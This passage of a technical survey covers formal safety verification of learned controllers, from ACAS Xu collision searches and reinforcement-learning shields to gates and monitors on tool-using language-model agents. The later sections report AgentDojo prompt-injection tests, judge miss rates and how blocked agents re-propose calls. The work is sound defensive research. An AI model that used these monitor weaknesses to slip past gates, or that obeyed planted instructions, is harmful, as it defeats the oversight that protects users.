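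In another case, the intruder approaches from the front left at 1,113 ft/s while the drone flies at 140 ft/s. The system advises a right turn as soon as the intruder comes within range, but the aircraft still come within 309 ft of each other. Bak and Tran point to the drone's low speed and suggest a longer range might solve the problem. The direction of the turn also matters, because under the same assumptions a steady weak left turn from the same moment would keep the aircraft about 2,700 ft apart.

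Both of these intruders fly at close to the speed of sound, which is unusual in air traffic. A third collision involves more ordinary speeds, with the drone at 111 ft/s (122 km/h) and the intruder at 390 ft/s (428 km/h). Shortly before the collision, the advice switches from a weak left turn to a strong right one as the intruder passes directly behind the drone. The system measures the intruder's direction from the drone on a scale from −180 to 180 degrees, and at that moment the value jumps from one end to the other. The network therefore receives a very different number, although the aircraft have barely moved. Bak and Tran consider this jump a likely cause of the collision, which would mean the fault lies partly in how the designers chose to represent the angle.

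### What the 32-minute proof covers

Many of the collisions involved a slow drone and a fast intruder, so Bak and Tran repeated the search with the drone's speed restricted to 1,000–1,200 ft/s. They used a finer grid, with steps of 250 ft and 50 ft/s. The new search ruled out every collision. It checked 3.7 million cases in about 32 minutes on a server with 128 virtual processors.

This is a closed-loop guarantee for the rounded system, but it does not prove that the original system is safe, because the original networks receive exact measurements. Near the boundary between two advisories, a network may advise a left turn for the exact state and a right turn for the rounded one. A second later, the two systems are in different states, and the proof covers only the rounded one. If the search finds a collision, though, anyone can replay it on the original networks to check it.

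Engineers could close this gap by installing the rounding step in the aircraft, so that the system they fly matches the one in the proof. Bak and Tran suggest that this could make certification easier, though usually with slightly worse performance.

The analysis would still check for collisions only once per second. Two aircraft flying head-on, each at 1,200 ft/s, move 2,400 ft relative to each other between checks, so they could cross the whole 1,000 ft width of the collision zone undetected. Bak and Tran note that existing methods could extend the analysis to cover the time between checks.

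The permitted speeds are also of little practical use, since 1,000 ft/s is about 1,100 km/h, faster than airliners cruise. The guarantee fails just below that speed. When Bak and Tran allowed speeds of 950 to 1,000 ft/s, they found a marginal collision in the original system, with the drone flying at 964 ft/s and the two aircraft 498.5 ft apart at the end.

### What 1.5 million simulations can miss

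Before this work, researchers had evaluated the networks in 1.5 million simulated encounters, with realistic manoeuvres and noisy sensors, and estimated the probability of a near mid-air collision at about 1 in 10,000. Such simulations typically compare the number of collisions with and without the system, so a system can do well even if it causes some collisions, as long as it prevents more.

Bak and Tran ran their own simulations to see whether random testing would have found the failures. They used the same favourable assumptions as in their search and chose starting states at random from the whole operating range. For each type of flight, they ran a hundred batches of 1.5 million encounters.

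| | Both aircraft at the same altitude | Relative altitude changing |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of collisions in 1.5 million runs | 17.07 | 0.07 |
| Approximate rate | 1 in 88,000 | 1 in 21 million |
| Highest drone speed in any simulated collision | 452 ft/s | 343 ft/s |
| Highest drone speed in a collision reported from the backward search | 882 ft/s | 964 ft/s |

A team that ran 1.5 million level encounters would almost certainly have noticed a problem. If it had run the same number of encounters with changing altitude, it would have had about a 93% chance of seeing no collisions. Collisions are rarer in these encounters because the aircraft must come close horizontally just as they reach the same altitude.

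In the simulated collisions in level flight, the drone averaged 133 ft/s and the intruder 998 ft/s. (One sentence in the paper reverses the two, but its figures and flight traces support this order.) Every intruder in these collisions flew at 928 ft/s or faster. The backward search found a collision with an intruder flying at 390 ft/s, so an engineer who saw only the simulations might have wrongly concluded that the system was safe against slower traffic.

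Simulation can still estimate how often collisions will happen, whereas a single counterexample from the search shows only that one is possible. This estimate requires a realistic model of traffic, as in the earlier evaluation. The rates in the table do not measure the risk in service, because the speeds and headings of real aircraft are not uniformly random. Simulation can also include manoeuvring intruders and noisy sensors without much extra difficulty.

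Adding these complications to a proof is much harder. Sheikhi and Bak (2023), in *Closed-Loop ACAS Xu Neural Network Verification*, proposed a series of test problems with sensor errors, imprecise turns, delays of up to a quarter of a second and a detailed F-16 model that uses 16 numbers to describe one aircraft. They judged that existing tools could not fully verify the original networks even with the simple flight model. If a faster intruder deliberately steers towards the drone, safety cannot be proved, because the drone cannot always escape.

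### Repairing a controller until it passes

After a search finds a collision, engineers have to fix the controller, but retraining it may remove one failure and introduce another. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) describes ReachECO, a procedure that changes only selected decisions and then verifies the controller again.

ReachECO works on controllers that divide the state space into cells and choose one action for each. The rounding is therefore part of the controller, which avoids the gap between the original and rounded versions of ACAS Xu. ReachECO starts from the permitted initial states and calculates an overestimate of the reachable set, one step at a time. If this overestimate includes a bad state, ReachECO looks for a different action in the cell where the last decision was made.

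Sometimes no action helps, as when a car is already too close to an obstacle to stop. ReachECO then goes back one or more steps and looks for an action after which the system can stay safe. Two failures may require different actions in the same cell, so a solver searches for a single set of changes that prevents every failure. Kresse and colleagues proved that any controller the procedure returns is safe in the environment model for the verified period. They also proved that the procedure always finishes, though it may report that it found no repair.

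In one of their test cases, a simulated car has to steer past two obstacles. The original controller completed 1,000 random runs without a collision, which suggests only that it fails in fewer than about 0.3% of runs. Verification found a possible collision after three steps. ReachECO changed the controller's actions in 39 cells, and the new version passed after 42 seconds. Kresse and colleagues acknowledge that some of the changes may have been unnecessary, because the reachable set was an overestimate.

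In a second test, a spacecraft had to obey a speed limit that fell as it approached a dock. One of three trained controllers needed no changes, one needed changes in five cells, and one in 3,309, which was less than a thousandth of one percent of its cells. In a third test, on cruise control, five trained controllers hit the car in front in 12% to 33% of simulated runs before repair. None did afterwards, and the proofs covered unlimited driving time.

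All the systems in these closed-loop proofs are small. The table gives the number of continuous quantities that describe each system's state, and the times were measured on different computers.

| System | Quantities in the state | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 2 | Five repaired controllers proved safe | About 19 seconds each |
| Julian and Kochenderfer's simplified horizontal system, at fixed speeds | 3 | Proved safe | 227 processor-hours |
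| Spacecraft docking | 4 | Three controllers proved safe until docking | 15 to 65 minutes each |
| Car with two obstacles | 4 | One repaired controller proved safe | 42 seconds |
| Rounded ACAS Xu prototype, fast drone only | 5, plus the time to loss of vertical separation | Proved safe | 32 minutes |

The difficulty of verification here depends more on the number of quantities in the state than on the size of the network. When Bak and Tran fixed both aircraft's speeds at the values Julian and Kochenderfer had used, their search proved the rounded prototype safe in about a minute, although its networks are larger. Kresse and colleagues call scaling to more quantities the most important challenge for future work, and Marzari and colleagues identify scale as the main bottleneck in multi-step verification.

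Marzari and colleagues list errors in the environment model as another open problem, and the cruise-control test illustrates it. In that test, ReachECO's guarantee assumes that the car in front never changes speed and that the following car can brake at 100 m/s². A car closing at 20 m/s would then need only 2 m to avoid a collision, compared with 25 m if it could brake at 8 m/s².

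## Reinforcement learning behind a shield

ReachECO repairs a controller after training, so it cannot prevent crashes during training. Such crashes matter far more on a real machine than in a simulator. In *reinforcement learning*, an agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each one, and gradually shifts towards the actions that bring the most reward in the long run. It has to try some bad actions to learn that they are bad.

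A *shield* is a component that, during and after training, blocks or replaces any action that could make a safety violation unavoidable. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) compute the shield before training from a safety specification and a *conservative abstraction*, a simplified model of the environment that allows at least everything the real environment can do. The abstraction can omit details irrelevant to safety, so it may be small even when the learner's task is complicated. The shield either gives the learner a list of permitted actions to choose from or checks the learner's chosen action and substitutes a safe one if necessary.

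### A game against the worst case

The specification and the abstraction define a game between two players. On each turn, the controller picks an action, and an imaginary opponent then picks any outcome the abstraction allows, however unlikely. The controller loses if the system ever violates the specification. The opponent represents bad luck as well as hostile behaviour.

Some states are lost before anything bad has happened, like a moving robot's inevitable collision states. Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025), in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, describe how to find them:

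1. Start with the set of states that violate the specification.
2. Add every state in which each available action has at least one possible outcome in the set.
3. Repeat step 2 until it adds nothing.

In symbols, if D₀ is the set of violating states, then

Dₙ₊₁ = Dₙ ∪ {s : every action in s has a possible outcome in Dₙ}

The abstraction has finitely many states, so the set eventually stops growing and reaches a *fixed point*, which another round would leave unchanged. The states outside the set form the *winning region*, W, where the controller can remain forever whatever the opponent does. W corresponds to the recoverable region in the Simplex architecture. The shield permits an action exactly when all its possible outcomes lie in W.

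### A water tank worked by hand

Alshiekh and colleagues illustrate the method with a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres and must never overflow or run dry. The learner must save energy, but it is not given the relation between the water level and the heater's consumption. Water flows in at 1 to 2 litres per second, only while the valve is open. It flows out at 0 to 1 litre per second. To limit wear, the valve must keep each new setting for at least three seconds.

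The level, measured in whole litres, must stay between 1 and 99. Each second, it rises by 0 to 2 litres if the valve is open and falls by 0 to 1 litre if it is closed. A state of the game consists of the level, the valve's setting and the number of seconds before the valve may switch again.

Near the top of the tank, the first round of step 2 adds the states in which the level is 98 or 99 and the valve has to stay open, because the level could reach 100 in the next second. The second round adds levels 96 and 97 if the valve has to stay open for two more seconds. The third round adds nothing. Opening the valve at 94 could lead to a lost state, level 96 with two seconds still to go. But 94 is itself safe if the controller is free to choose, because it can leave the valve closed. Opening at 93 is safe because 93 + 3 × 2 = 99, but the shield must forbid opening at any higher level.

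The same reasoning applies when the tank is nearly empty. Closing the valve at 4 is safe, because 4 − 3 × 1 = 1, but closing it at 3 could empty the tank, so the shield must forbid closing below 4. Whenever the valve is free to switch, the shield must also force it to close if the level is above 97 and to open if the level is 1.

Alshiekh and colleagues' algorithm gives the same limits of 93 and 4. Its version of the game has 602 states, and computing the shield took less than a second.

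### Why the learner does not matter

The theorem about the shield is that every run that the environment, the shield and the learner can produce together satisfies the specification, and that the shield always leaves at least one action available. It has several conditions:

- The environment is a *Markov decision process*, which means that the probability of each outcome depends only on the current state and the chosen action.
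- The abstraction allows everything that this process can do.
- The system starts in the winning region.
- The shield receives correct information about the state.

The proof is an induction like the one for the Simplex architecture. Every permitted action keeps the system in W, and every state in W has at least one permitted action. The proof requires only that the learner pick one of these actions, so it holds whether the learner has learned the task perfectly, learned it wrongly or is choosing at random. A shield can therefore give a closed-loop guarantee for a network of any size without anyone analysing the network.

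The safety guarantee applies to the learner and the shield together. When the shield replaces a learner's unsafe actions, the learner may keep proposing them, and Alshiekh and colleagues warn that this can happen even if it is penalised for each one. The shield therefore has to stay in place after training.

A second theorem shows that the shield blocks an action only if at least one environment that fits the abstraction would make a violation possible after that action, whatever the learner did next. No safe shield could therefore interfere less, given only the abstraction.

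### When the water comes in too fast

Suppose the pressure in the water main rises so that the open valve lets in 3 litres per second. The level is 93, nobody is using any water, and the learner opens the valve. The shield permits this, which would be correct if the valve delivered at most 2 litres per second. The level reaches 96 after one second and 99 after two, and the tank overflows during the third. Closing the valve early would prevent the overflow but break the rule about wear. Any steady inflow above about 2.33 litres per second would cause the same problem.

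The shield's program has no faults. If its designers had used 3 litres per second in the abstraction, the shield would have forbidden opening above 90, and the tank would not have overflowed.

The construction can make things worse when an observation contradicts the abstraction. Alshiekh and colleagues count such an observation as a win for the controller, because the shield only has to work in environments that fit the abstraction. They call the resulting state a *paradise state*, and the game remains won from then on. If the shield tracks the level litre by litre, a reading of 96 after one second shows that the model is wrong, but it also puts the shield in this state, where it permits every action at every level. An engineer can avoid this by making such an observation trigger an alarm and a fallback, as a model monitor does.

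### The first experiments

Alshiekh and colleagues also tested shields on a simulated car, the video game Seaquest and a robot in two grid worlds. In a 9 by 9 grid, the robot had to visit coloured regions in order without hitting a wall or spending more than two steps in a row on a bomb. Computing the shield took 2 seconds for this grid and 0.6 seconds for a 15 by 9 grid with a moving opponent. Only the unshielded robots incurred negative rewards.

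In one experiment, a simulated car had to learn to drive clockwise round a block. It moved 3 pixels per step in a 480-by-480-pixel world and could turn by up to 7.5 degrees at a time. The shielded learner never crashed and learned faster than the unshielded one, which was still crashing into walls at the end of training. In the game Seaquest, the shield made a submarine surface before its oxygen ran out, and scores were about the same as without the shield.

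What an agent learns depends on how the shield corrects it. In the larger grid, the robot found the best path only when it gave the shield a ranking of three actions and received no penalty for the unsafe ones. Otherwise, it learned a worse path.

These experiments show that a shield can require little computation and can even speed up learning. They do not test what happens when the abstraction is wrong, because in both grid worlds the abstraction described the simulation exactly.

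### Accepting a little risk

If every route carries some tiny chance of a collision, the controller loses the game from the start, and no shield can exclude all risk. Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, therefore replace the imaginary opponent with probabilities. For each action, a model checker calculates the lowest probability of an accident that the agent can still achieve afterwards. Call this risk(a). The shield permits action a if

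δ · risk(a) ≤ the lowest risk of any available action

where δ is a number between 0 and 1. If the safest action carries a risk of 1% and δ is 0.5, the shield permits actions with a risk of up to 2%. A δ of 1 permits only the safest actions, and a δ of 0 permits everything.

Jansen and colleagues tested a shield on the game Pac-Man, in which a character collects dots in a maze while ghosts chase it. The shield looked ten steps ahead, using a model of the ghosts' behaviour learned from watching them in small mazes, so it relied on ghosts behaving similarly in larger ones. During 300 training games in a small maze with one ghost, the shield raised the share of wins from 4% to 84%. With three ghosts, the share rose only from 1% to 7%. With four ghosts in a large maze, the learner won no games with or without the shield, although the shield raised its average score from −129 to 340. Looking ten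 steps ahead was not enough to keep several ghosts from surrounding the character.

A δ-shield limits the risk of each action relative to the alternatives, but not the total risk. Jansen and colleagues acknowledge that a series of bad choices may still lead to a violation with high probability, because each risk figure assumes the safest possible behaviour from then on. Könighofer and colleagues show how this can happen even with a fixed limit. In their example, the accepted risk is 10% over four steps, and in each step the agent can either move safely or take an action with a 10% chance of disaster. A shield that checks only whether the agent could still stay within the limit from its current state will permit the risky action every time. If the agent takes it in all four steps, the probability of disaster is 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%.

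Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) proved in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* that no design can remove this difficulty entirely. Suppose a robot is equally likely to arrive at either of two junctions, each with one action that leads to certain failure, and the accepted risk is 50%. A robot that would take the fatal action at only one junction fails half the time, which is within the limit, but a robot that would take it at both always fails. Each run takes the robot to only one junction, so the shield has no information about what it would have done at the other. If the shield permits both fatal actions, it is unsafe, but if it blocks either one, it interferes with a robot whose overall risk was acceptable.

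Heck and colleagues therefore designed shields that always keep the total risk within the limit, although they sometimes interfere unnecessarily. These shields account for the agent's earlier choices and grow more permissive as they process more of its behaviour. The table shows results for a simulated delivery drone that ignores safety unless a shield intervenes, with an accepted risk of 20%.

| Shield | Probability of failure | Share of the drone's choices allowed |
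|---|---|---|
| None | 24.0% | 100% |
| Classical shield, which takes no risk | 0% | 20.7% |
| Variant of the δ-shield | 24.0% | 100% |
| New shield, built while the drone operates | 16.0% | 53.8% |
| New shield, built from recorded behaviour | 20.0% | 65.6% |

Here the δ-shield variant made no difference, and the classical shield blocked almost four in five choices. The new shields are an improvement, but they require a complete and correct table of the environment's probabilities.

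### Learning under a verified hybrid model

The water tank's game works in whole litres and whole seconds. Fulton and Platzer (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods*, start instead from a hybrid program with a safety theorem proved in KeYmaera X, and generate ModelPlex monitors from it. As long as the latest measurements fit the model, the learner may choose only actions that the controller monitor accepts. When they do not fit, it may choose any action, including those that the model classifies as unsafe. They call this method *justified speculative control*, and argue that a model gives no good reason to rule out an action once it no longer describes what is happening.

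Every state the learner visits is provably safe if the environment fits the model throughout. Like the shield's theorem, this holds for any learning algorithm. The period of free choice, unlike the paradise state, ends as soon as the measurements fit the model again, but nothing guarantees safety during it. In the flooding tank, closing the valve is sensible even though the model is wrong, but a learner with a free choice might leave it open. A fallback controller seems better for a real machine when a simple action, such as braking or landing, is likely to help no matter what has gone wrong. Free exploration makes more sense in a simulator, or where nobody knows a good fallback.

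Fulton and Platzer tested the method on a simulated car that follows another. After training, they ran each learned controller from 12,848 starting states. In some tests, they randomly disturbed the gap between the cars with a probability of 5%, a disturbance the model did not account for. The table gives the outcomes after 100,000 training steps.

| Learner | Crashes | Loses the car ahead | Follows steadily |
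|---|---|---|---|
| With monitors | 0 | 12,375 | 473 |
| Without monitors | 10,492 | 2,284 | 72 |
| With monitors, gap disturbed | 5 | 12,359 | 484 |
| Without monitors, gap disturbed | 10,561 | 2,242 | 45 |

The monitors eliminated crashes when the model was accurate and almost eliminated them when it was slightly wrong. However, in about 96% of cases the car braked so much that it lost the one ahead, which satisfies the safety property but is poor cruise control. Fulton and Platzer also tried rewarding the learner for returning to conditions that the model describes. When they raised the probability of a disturbance to 50%, this reward reduced crashes from 41 to 34.

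### Learning the environment model as well

Someone has to give a shield a model of its environment, and a realistic model can be very large. Könighofer and colleagues report that current methods can handle billions of states, but that real applications may need far more. Researchers first applied shields to video games and have only recently moved to robotics and driving. According to Marzari and colleagues, demonstrations so far have mainly used small environments with discrete states.

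*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents software that automatically generates the model and the shield from a simulated grid world. In a test where the agent could slip into lava, learners behind shields with risk thresholds of 1% and 0.1% had few accidents. An unshielded learner earned a reasonable reward but kept having accidents throughout training. This automation works because the grid world is defined by the simulator's rules, which is not true of a warehouse or a street.

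*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that estimates the probabilities during training instead. The software counts how often each action leads to each outcome, updates the model and recomputes the shield. For an action that can end in a slip or no slip, one of the paper's formulas starts from a mild assumption that both can happen. It then estimates the probability of a slip as 1/10 after eight attempts without one, and 1/100 after 98. The shield can therefore start out strict and loosen as evidence accumulates.

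The method requires a complete list of the possible outcomes of each action. If the list omits an outcome, no amount of data can give it a probability above zero. Brorholt and colleagues also assume that the environment does not change. Suppose the floor becomes wet after those 98 attempts, and the robot now slips half the time. After ten more attempts with five slips, the formula puts the slip probability at 6/110, or about 5%, instead of 50%. Other researchers have built shields that adapt to changes, but Brorholt and colleagues note that these need access to the equations that govern the environment.

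### The price of caution

A single risk estimate doesn't show how little data it may be based on, so Brorholt and colleagues also use ranges. Suppose the data show only that an action's risk is between 10% and 30%, and the limit is 20%. A *robust* shield uses the upper bound and blocks the action, while an *optimistic* shield uses the lower bound and permits it. The robust shield is safer at first, but it may prevent the agent from collecting the data that would narrow the range. In the extreme case, the agent can hardly explore, and neither its skill nor the shield improves. The optimistic shield avoids this problem by permitting actions whose risk may turn out to be above the limit.

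Caution can also reduce performance when the model is fully known. Könighofer and colleagues simulated a drone that delivers a package among buildings, with a 5% chance in each cell of the map that wind pushes it off course. Without a shield, the drone learned the shortest and narrowest route, close to the walls. With shields that accepted a 3% or 5% risk over the next 20 steps, it still flew between the buildings but kept slightly further from them. With a shield that accepted no risk, it flew all the way round them and received a lower final reward. The drone learned faster and received higher rewards with the two shields that accepted some risk than with the zero-risk shield or no shield, so moderate caution improved both performance and safety in this case.

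## Gates on the actions of language-model agents

A shield needs a model of what each action can lead to. Nobody has such a model for an assistant that reads a person's email and spends their money, because its environment includes other people, their software and whatever they write. Engineers can still write rules about the assistant's own actions and check each action against those rules before it takes effect.

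A *tool-using agent* is a language model connected to other programs, called tools. The model writes a proposed call, such as a transfer of $200 to Dana. Ordinary software runs the call and adds the result to the text the model reads before it proposes the next one. A *gate* checks a proposed call before it runs, then allows, blocks or rewrites it. Many of these calls are irreversible, so an alarm raised after a harmful call has run comes too late to prevent the harm.

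### An assistant with three rules

Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, studies an assistant that can send email and transfer money under three rules:

- Transfers to any one recipient must not exceed a fixed cap per day.
- After the user revokes the assistant's access, it must send nothing more.
- It must not email personal data to anyone who is not on an approved list.

A gate can compute exactly whether a transfer would exceed the daily cap and whether the user has revoked access. For the cap, it keeps a running total for each recipient and day, and allows a transfer only if the total plus the new amount stays within the cap. If the cap is $500 and Dana has already received $450 today, the gate allows another $50 but blocks $100. The gate must get the date from a trusted clock. For revocation, it needs to store only whether the user has revoked access.

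The third rule is harder to check than whether a recipient is on a list, because whether an email contains personal data depends on the email's meaning. The gate therefore needs a *judge*, usually another language model, which will sometimes be wrong.

### What a gate can enforce exactly

Ray requires two things of a gate. It must be *sound*, meaning that the actions that take effect never break the rule, whatever the agent proposes. It must also be *transparent*, meaning that if the agent's proposals all comply with the rule, the gate leaves them all unchanged. For example, a gate that blocks everything is sound but not transparent.

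Ray proved that a gate can meet both requirements exactly when the rule is a safety property and the gate can compute which action would break it. The theorem assumes that at least one course of behaviour satisfies the rule and that the gate has correct answers to any question the rule depends on. The gate adds the proposed action to the history of actions so far. If the longer history would violate the rule, the gate blocks the action and leaves the history unchanged.

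The rule "every payment is eventually confirmed" is not a safety property, and no gate that is both sound and transparent can enforce it. If the gate blocks a payment the assistant proposes, it is not transparent, because the confirmation might have followed. If it allows the payment, it is not sound, because the confirmation might never come and the money has already gone. Rewriting the payment does not help, because an equivalent payment has the same problem and a different action would alter compliant behaviour.

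Some older enforcement methods handle this rule by holding the payment back until the confirmation arrives, then releasing both. These methods work only if actions can be delayed, whereas Ray's gate must decide immediately. A designer can often substitute a stricter rule, such as "no payment before its confirmation", which is a safety property.

Enforcing rules can be easier than analysing them. A designer might want to know whether a set of rules could ever block anything, since rules that never do are probably a mistake. Ray proved that no algorithm can answer this for every rule set if the rules may use two counters that go down as well as up. Such rules can simulate a two-counter machine, which is also used to prove the undecidability result for hybrid automata. An algorithm does exist if counters only go up and the rules compare each one with fixed numbers, as in a spending cap.

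### From written rules to working gates

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) presents a small language for writing rules that each specify an event, a condition and a response. In the paper's example, a user asks an assistant to send $100 to Bob. Bob is normally the user's son, but a new colleague might have the same name, so the rule requires confirmation if the recipient is not a verified family member. A rule can also stop the agent, run a predefined action or make the language model re-examine its plan.

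In tests, AgentSpec's rules prevented more than 90% of unsafe code executions and took milliseconds to check. Wang and colleagues also had OpenAI's o1 model write rules for simulated household robots. About 96% of the actions these rules flagged were unsafe, but they caught only 71% of the unsafe actions. AgentSpec enforces its rules but does not prove that they are sufficient or that the code behind a condition such as "verified family member" is correct.

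Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *LEANGUARD*, proved that their gate interprets its rules correctly, meaning that it allows a call only if the call satisfies the rules' mathematical definition. They write the rules in Lean, a language for writing programs and computer-checked proofs about them. Rules can refer to the past, for example by requiring that the customer has already confirmed this exact exchange. If a rule needs information that is missing, the gate blocks the call.

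This theorem applies in practice only if two assumptions about the environment hold: the gate's information matches the real state of the system, and every consequential call passes through the gate. The rules must also express what the company wants. Sankar and colleagues tested five models on customer-service tasks. The agents executed at least 33 calls that the rules forbade without the gate, and none with it. A language-model judge still found breaches of the company's written policy in 5.6% of gated episodes, compared with 9.7% of ungated ones. The judge can make mistakes, but the formal rules also covered only part of the written policy.

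*MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) starts from a manual written for people. Language models translate the manual into temporal logic and limits on the details of each call. Software then builds a game between the agent and its environment, much as for a shield, and works out which calls would make compliance impossible. In a travel example, the agent must check the distance before booking and may not book a flight if it is under 500 km.

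MENTOR also suggests a next step, because an agent told only that a call is forbidden may keep repeating it. To handle unfinished duties, it prevents the agent from ending the task while a required booking is missing, up to a limit on the number of calls. "Do not finish before the booking succeeds" is a safety property, so a gate can enforce it, even though no gate can make the booking succeed.

Anand and colleagues measured how often an agent complied in all five attempts at a task. The rate rose from 0% to 76% for the small model Llama 3.1 on one set of banking tasks, and from 21% to 40% for GPT-5.4 mini on a set of retail tasks. The guarantee covers only the translated rules, which nobody has proved faithful to the manual. It also depends on a language model correctly converting the user's request and some tool results into facts the gate can use. If that model records a 400 km trip as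 longer than 500 km, the gate will correctly apply the rules to a false fact and allow a flight.

### Rules that need a judge

A judge typically gives each proposed action a risk score, and the gate blocks the action if the score reaches a threshold. A lower threshold misses fewer violations but blocks more harmless actions. Ray illustrates this with a simulated judge whose scores follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 0 for harmless actions and 2.5 for violations. The table gives the resulting error rates for three thresholds.

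| Threshold | Violations missed | Harmless actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2% | 31% |
| 1.25 | 11% | 11% |
| 2.0 | 31% | 2% |

Ray uses a classical result in statistics to show that, for any judge, there is a best trade-off between the two errors that no rule based on the same information can beat. Small miss rates also add up, like the risks that a δ-shield accepts. If a gate misses each violation independently with a probability of 1%, it has about an 18% chance of letting through at least one of 20.

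Better information can improve the trade-off. Ray took 123 tool calls from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents carry out office tasks while some of the material they read contains planted instructions. Each call appeared in two versions that differed only in whether the instruction behind it came from the user or from untrusted tool output. A judge that saw only the call could do no better than chance at telling the versions apart. With the context included, a judge with 7 billion parameters ranked the unauthorised version as riskier in about 97% of pairs, counting ties as half. A judge with 3 billion parameters did so in 56%.

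A designer can also choose the threshold by scoring n known violations and sorting the scores from low to high. To miss at most a fraction δ of future violations on average, the designer sets the threshold at the score in position (n + 1)δ, rounded down. This guarantee holds for any judge if future violations resemble the known ones. If the position rounds down to zero, the gate must block everything, so a 5% target needs at least 19 examples.

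Ray applied this method to 23 judges using 97 ordinary instructions and 35 harmful ones from AgentDojo. Each run used half of the harmful instructions as examples, too few for a 5% target, so all 23 gates blocked everything. With a 10% target, a gate using the Gemma 2 judge missed about 1% of violations but blocked 78% of harmless instructions. In a separate test on 60 tool calls, some involving personal data, a 7-billion-parameter judge missed 6% of violations and blocked only 3% of harmless calls. A judge's error rates on one kind of action are therefore a poor guide to its performance on another.

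### Replacing the judge with labels

Another way to enforce the personal-data rule is to track where data comes from. An engineer could label everything in a customer database as secret and program the email tool not to send secret text to anyone outside the approved list, so no judge would have to interpret the email. However, the gate would block a harmless count of customers if the assistant calculated it from the database, and it would miss personal data from an unlabelled source.

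Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, built LLMbda, a programming language for agents in which every value carries labels, such as "secret". When a program combines values, the result inherits their labels. If secret text enters a conversation with a language model, everything the model writes afterwards in that conversation is also labelled secret. A program can avoid this by making a temporary copy of the conversation, having the model read the text in the copy, and then discarding it. The model's answer is still labelled secret, but the label does not spread to the original conversation.

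LLMbda guarantees a form of *noninterference*. If two runs start with the same public data but different secrets, results without a secret label must have the same probabilities in both runs, except that the secrets may affect whether a run finishes. The guarantee also prevents untrusted data from influencing results labelled as trusted. It covers every LLMbda program, including code the model writes during a run. Garby and colleagues proved it in Lean for the actual software that calls the model.

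On AgentDojo's banking tasks, an LLMbda agent resisted attack in all but two of 1,296 runs. It completed about as many tasks as CaMeL, an earlier defence, did without its policy checks. Switching those checks on halved the number of tasks CaMeL completed. LLMbda's theorem holds only if engineers label the data correctly. Programs may also need to remove an untrusted label, and LLMbda has an explicit command for this so that reviewers can find every place where it happens.

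### How blocking changes the next proposal

To the agent, a gate is part of the environment. When the gate blocks a call, the model receives a refusal instead of a result, which can change everything it proposes afterwards. Some gates rely on this effect. In *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (2026), the agent receives an explanation of the problem and must either give up or propose a revised call, which the gate checks again.

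Ray proved that records of ungated runs may be insufficient to predict how a gated agent will behave. The proof compares two systems that each propose two actions. In both, the first action is a violation with probability q, and if that action goes ahead, the second is always harmless. The judge gives every action the same score, so its scores don't distinguish violations from harmless actions. Without a gate, the two systems produce identical records.

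A gate that must never let a violation through has to block the first action in both systems. The first system then always proposes something harmless, which the gate can allow. The second may propose another violation, with probability p, so the gate has to block again. On average, it blocks 1 − q harmless actions in the first system and (1 − q) + (1 − p) in the second. If p and q are both one half, that is 0.5 against 1. No analysis of the ungated records could reveal this difference, because it depends on how each system responds to a block.

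After a block, it can also help a gate to remember the score of the proposal it blocked. In another of Ray's examples, a first proposal is probably a violation if its score is high and probably harmless if it is low. If the gate blocks it, the agent makes a second proposal, whose score is always the same. That second proposal is a violation 60% of the time if the first score was high and 2% of the time if it was low. With the overall risk limited to 5%, the best gate that remembers the first score blocks an average of 0.55 harmless proposals, compared with 0.86 for the best gate that uses only the current score and the step number.

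An exact rule such as the spending cap still holds despite these results, because soundness covers every possible sequence of proposals, including those an agent makes in response to blocks, just as a shield's theorem covers every learner. Feedback does affect estimates of how many tasks the agent will complete, how many calls the gate will block and how often a fallible judge will miss a violation. A threshold chosen from examples may also become unreliable, because the violations an agent proposes after a block may not resemble the examples.

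### Alarms in recorded runs

Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, replayed AgentDojo's existing records through a monitor. The records came from agents running OpenAI's GPT-4o without any defence. The monitor applied five general rules, each requiring approval before one type of risky action, such as deleting data, moving money or sending information out.

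The rules raised an alarm in 1,354 of 1,931 successful attacks (70.1%). They also raised one in 36 of 123 harmless runs (29.3%, 95% confidence interval 22.0% to 37.8%). In the banking tasks, the rates were 97.4% for successful attacks and 79.2% for harmless runs.

Most of this imprecision comes from gaps in the records. AgentDojo does not record approvals, so a rule against payments without approval becomes a rule against all payments. Kekatos and colleagues note that a simple search for risky types of action would have given the same results. Rules about recent events have a similar problem, because the records contain no timestamps. When the records did show the source of a payee's details, more specific rules could better separate attacks from ordinary work.

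The 29.3% is also not the share of harmless tasks that a gate would stop agents from finishing, because a blocked agent might ask for approval and then finish its task, or it might give up. Kekatos and colleagues did not run any agents, and they left how agents adapt to blocks as a question for future work.

### Tests with the gate in the loop

Ray ran agents with gates. A small model (7 billion parameters) worked through 949 AgentDojo episodes under each of three conditions. Each episode contained a planted instruction.

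| Gate | Calls blocked | Successful attacks | User tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 45 | 25.4% |
| 7-billion-parameter judge, lenient threshold | 12% | 30 | 24.3% |
| 3-billion-parameter judge, strict threshold | 78% | 4 | 18.0% |

The strict gate stopped most attacks but blocked nearly four in five calls. Much of the disruption occurred in a group of 560 office tasks in which no attack had succeeded even without a gate. On these tasks, the gate blocked 85% of calls and cut task completion from 26.4% to 16.3%. Across all the tasks, the lenient gate's effect on attacks was too small to distinguish from chance. A small agent completes few tasks and few attacks succeed against it, so these rates may not apply to stronger models.

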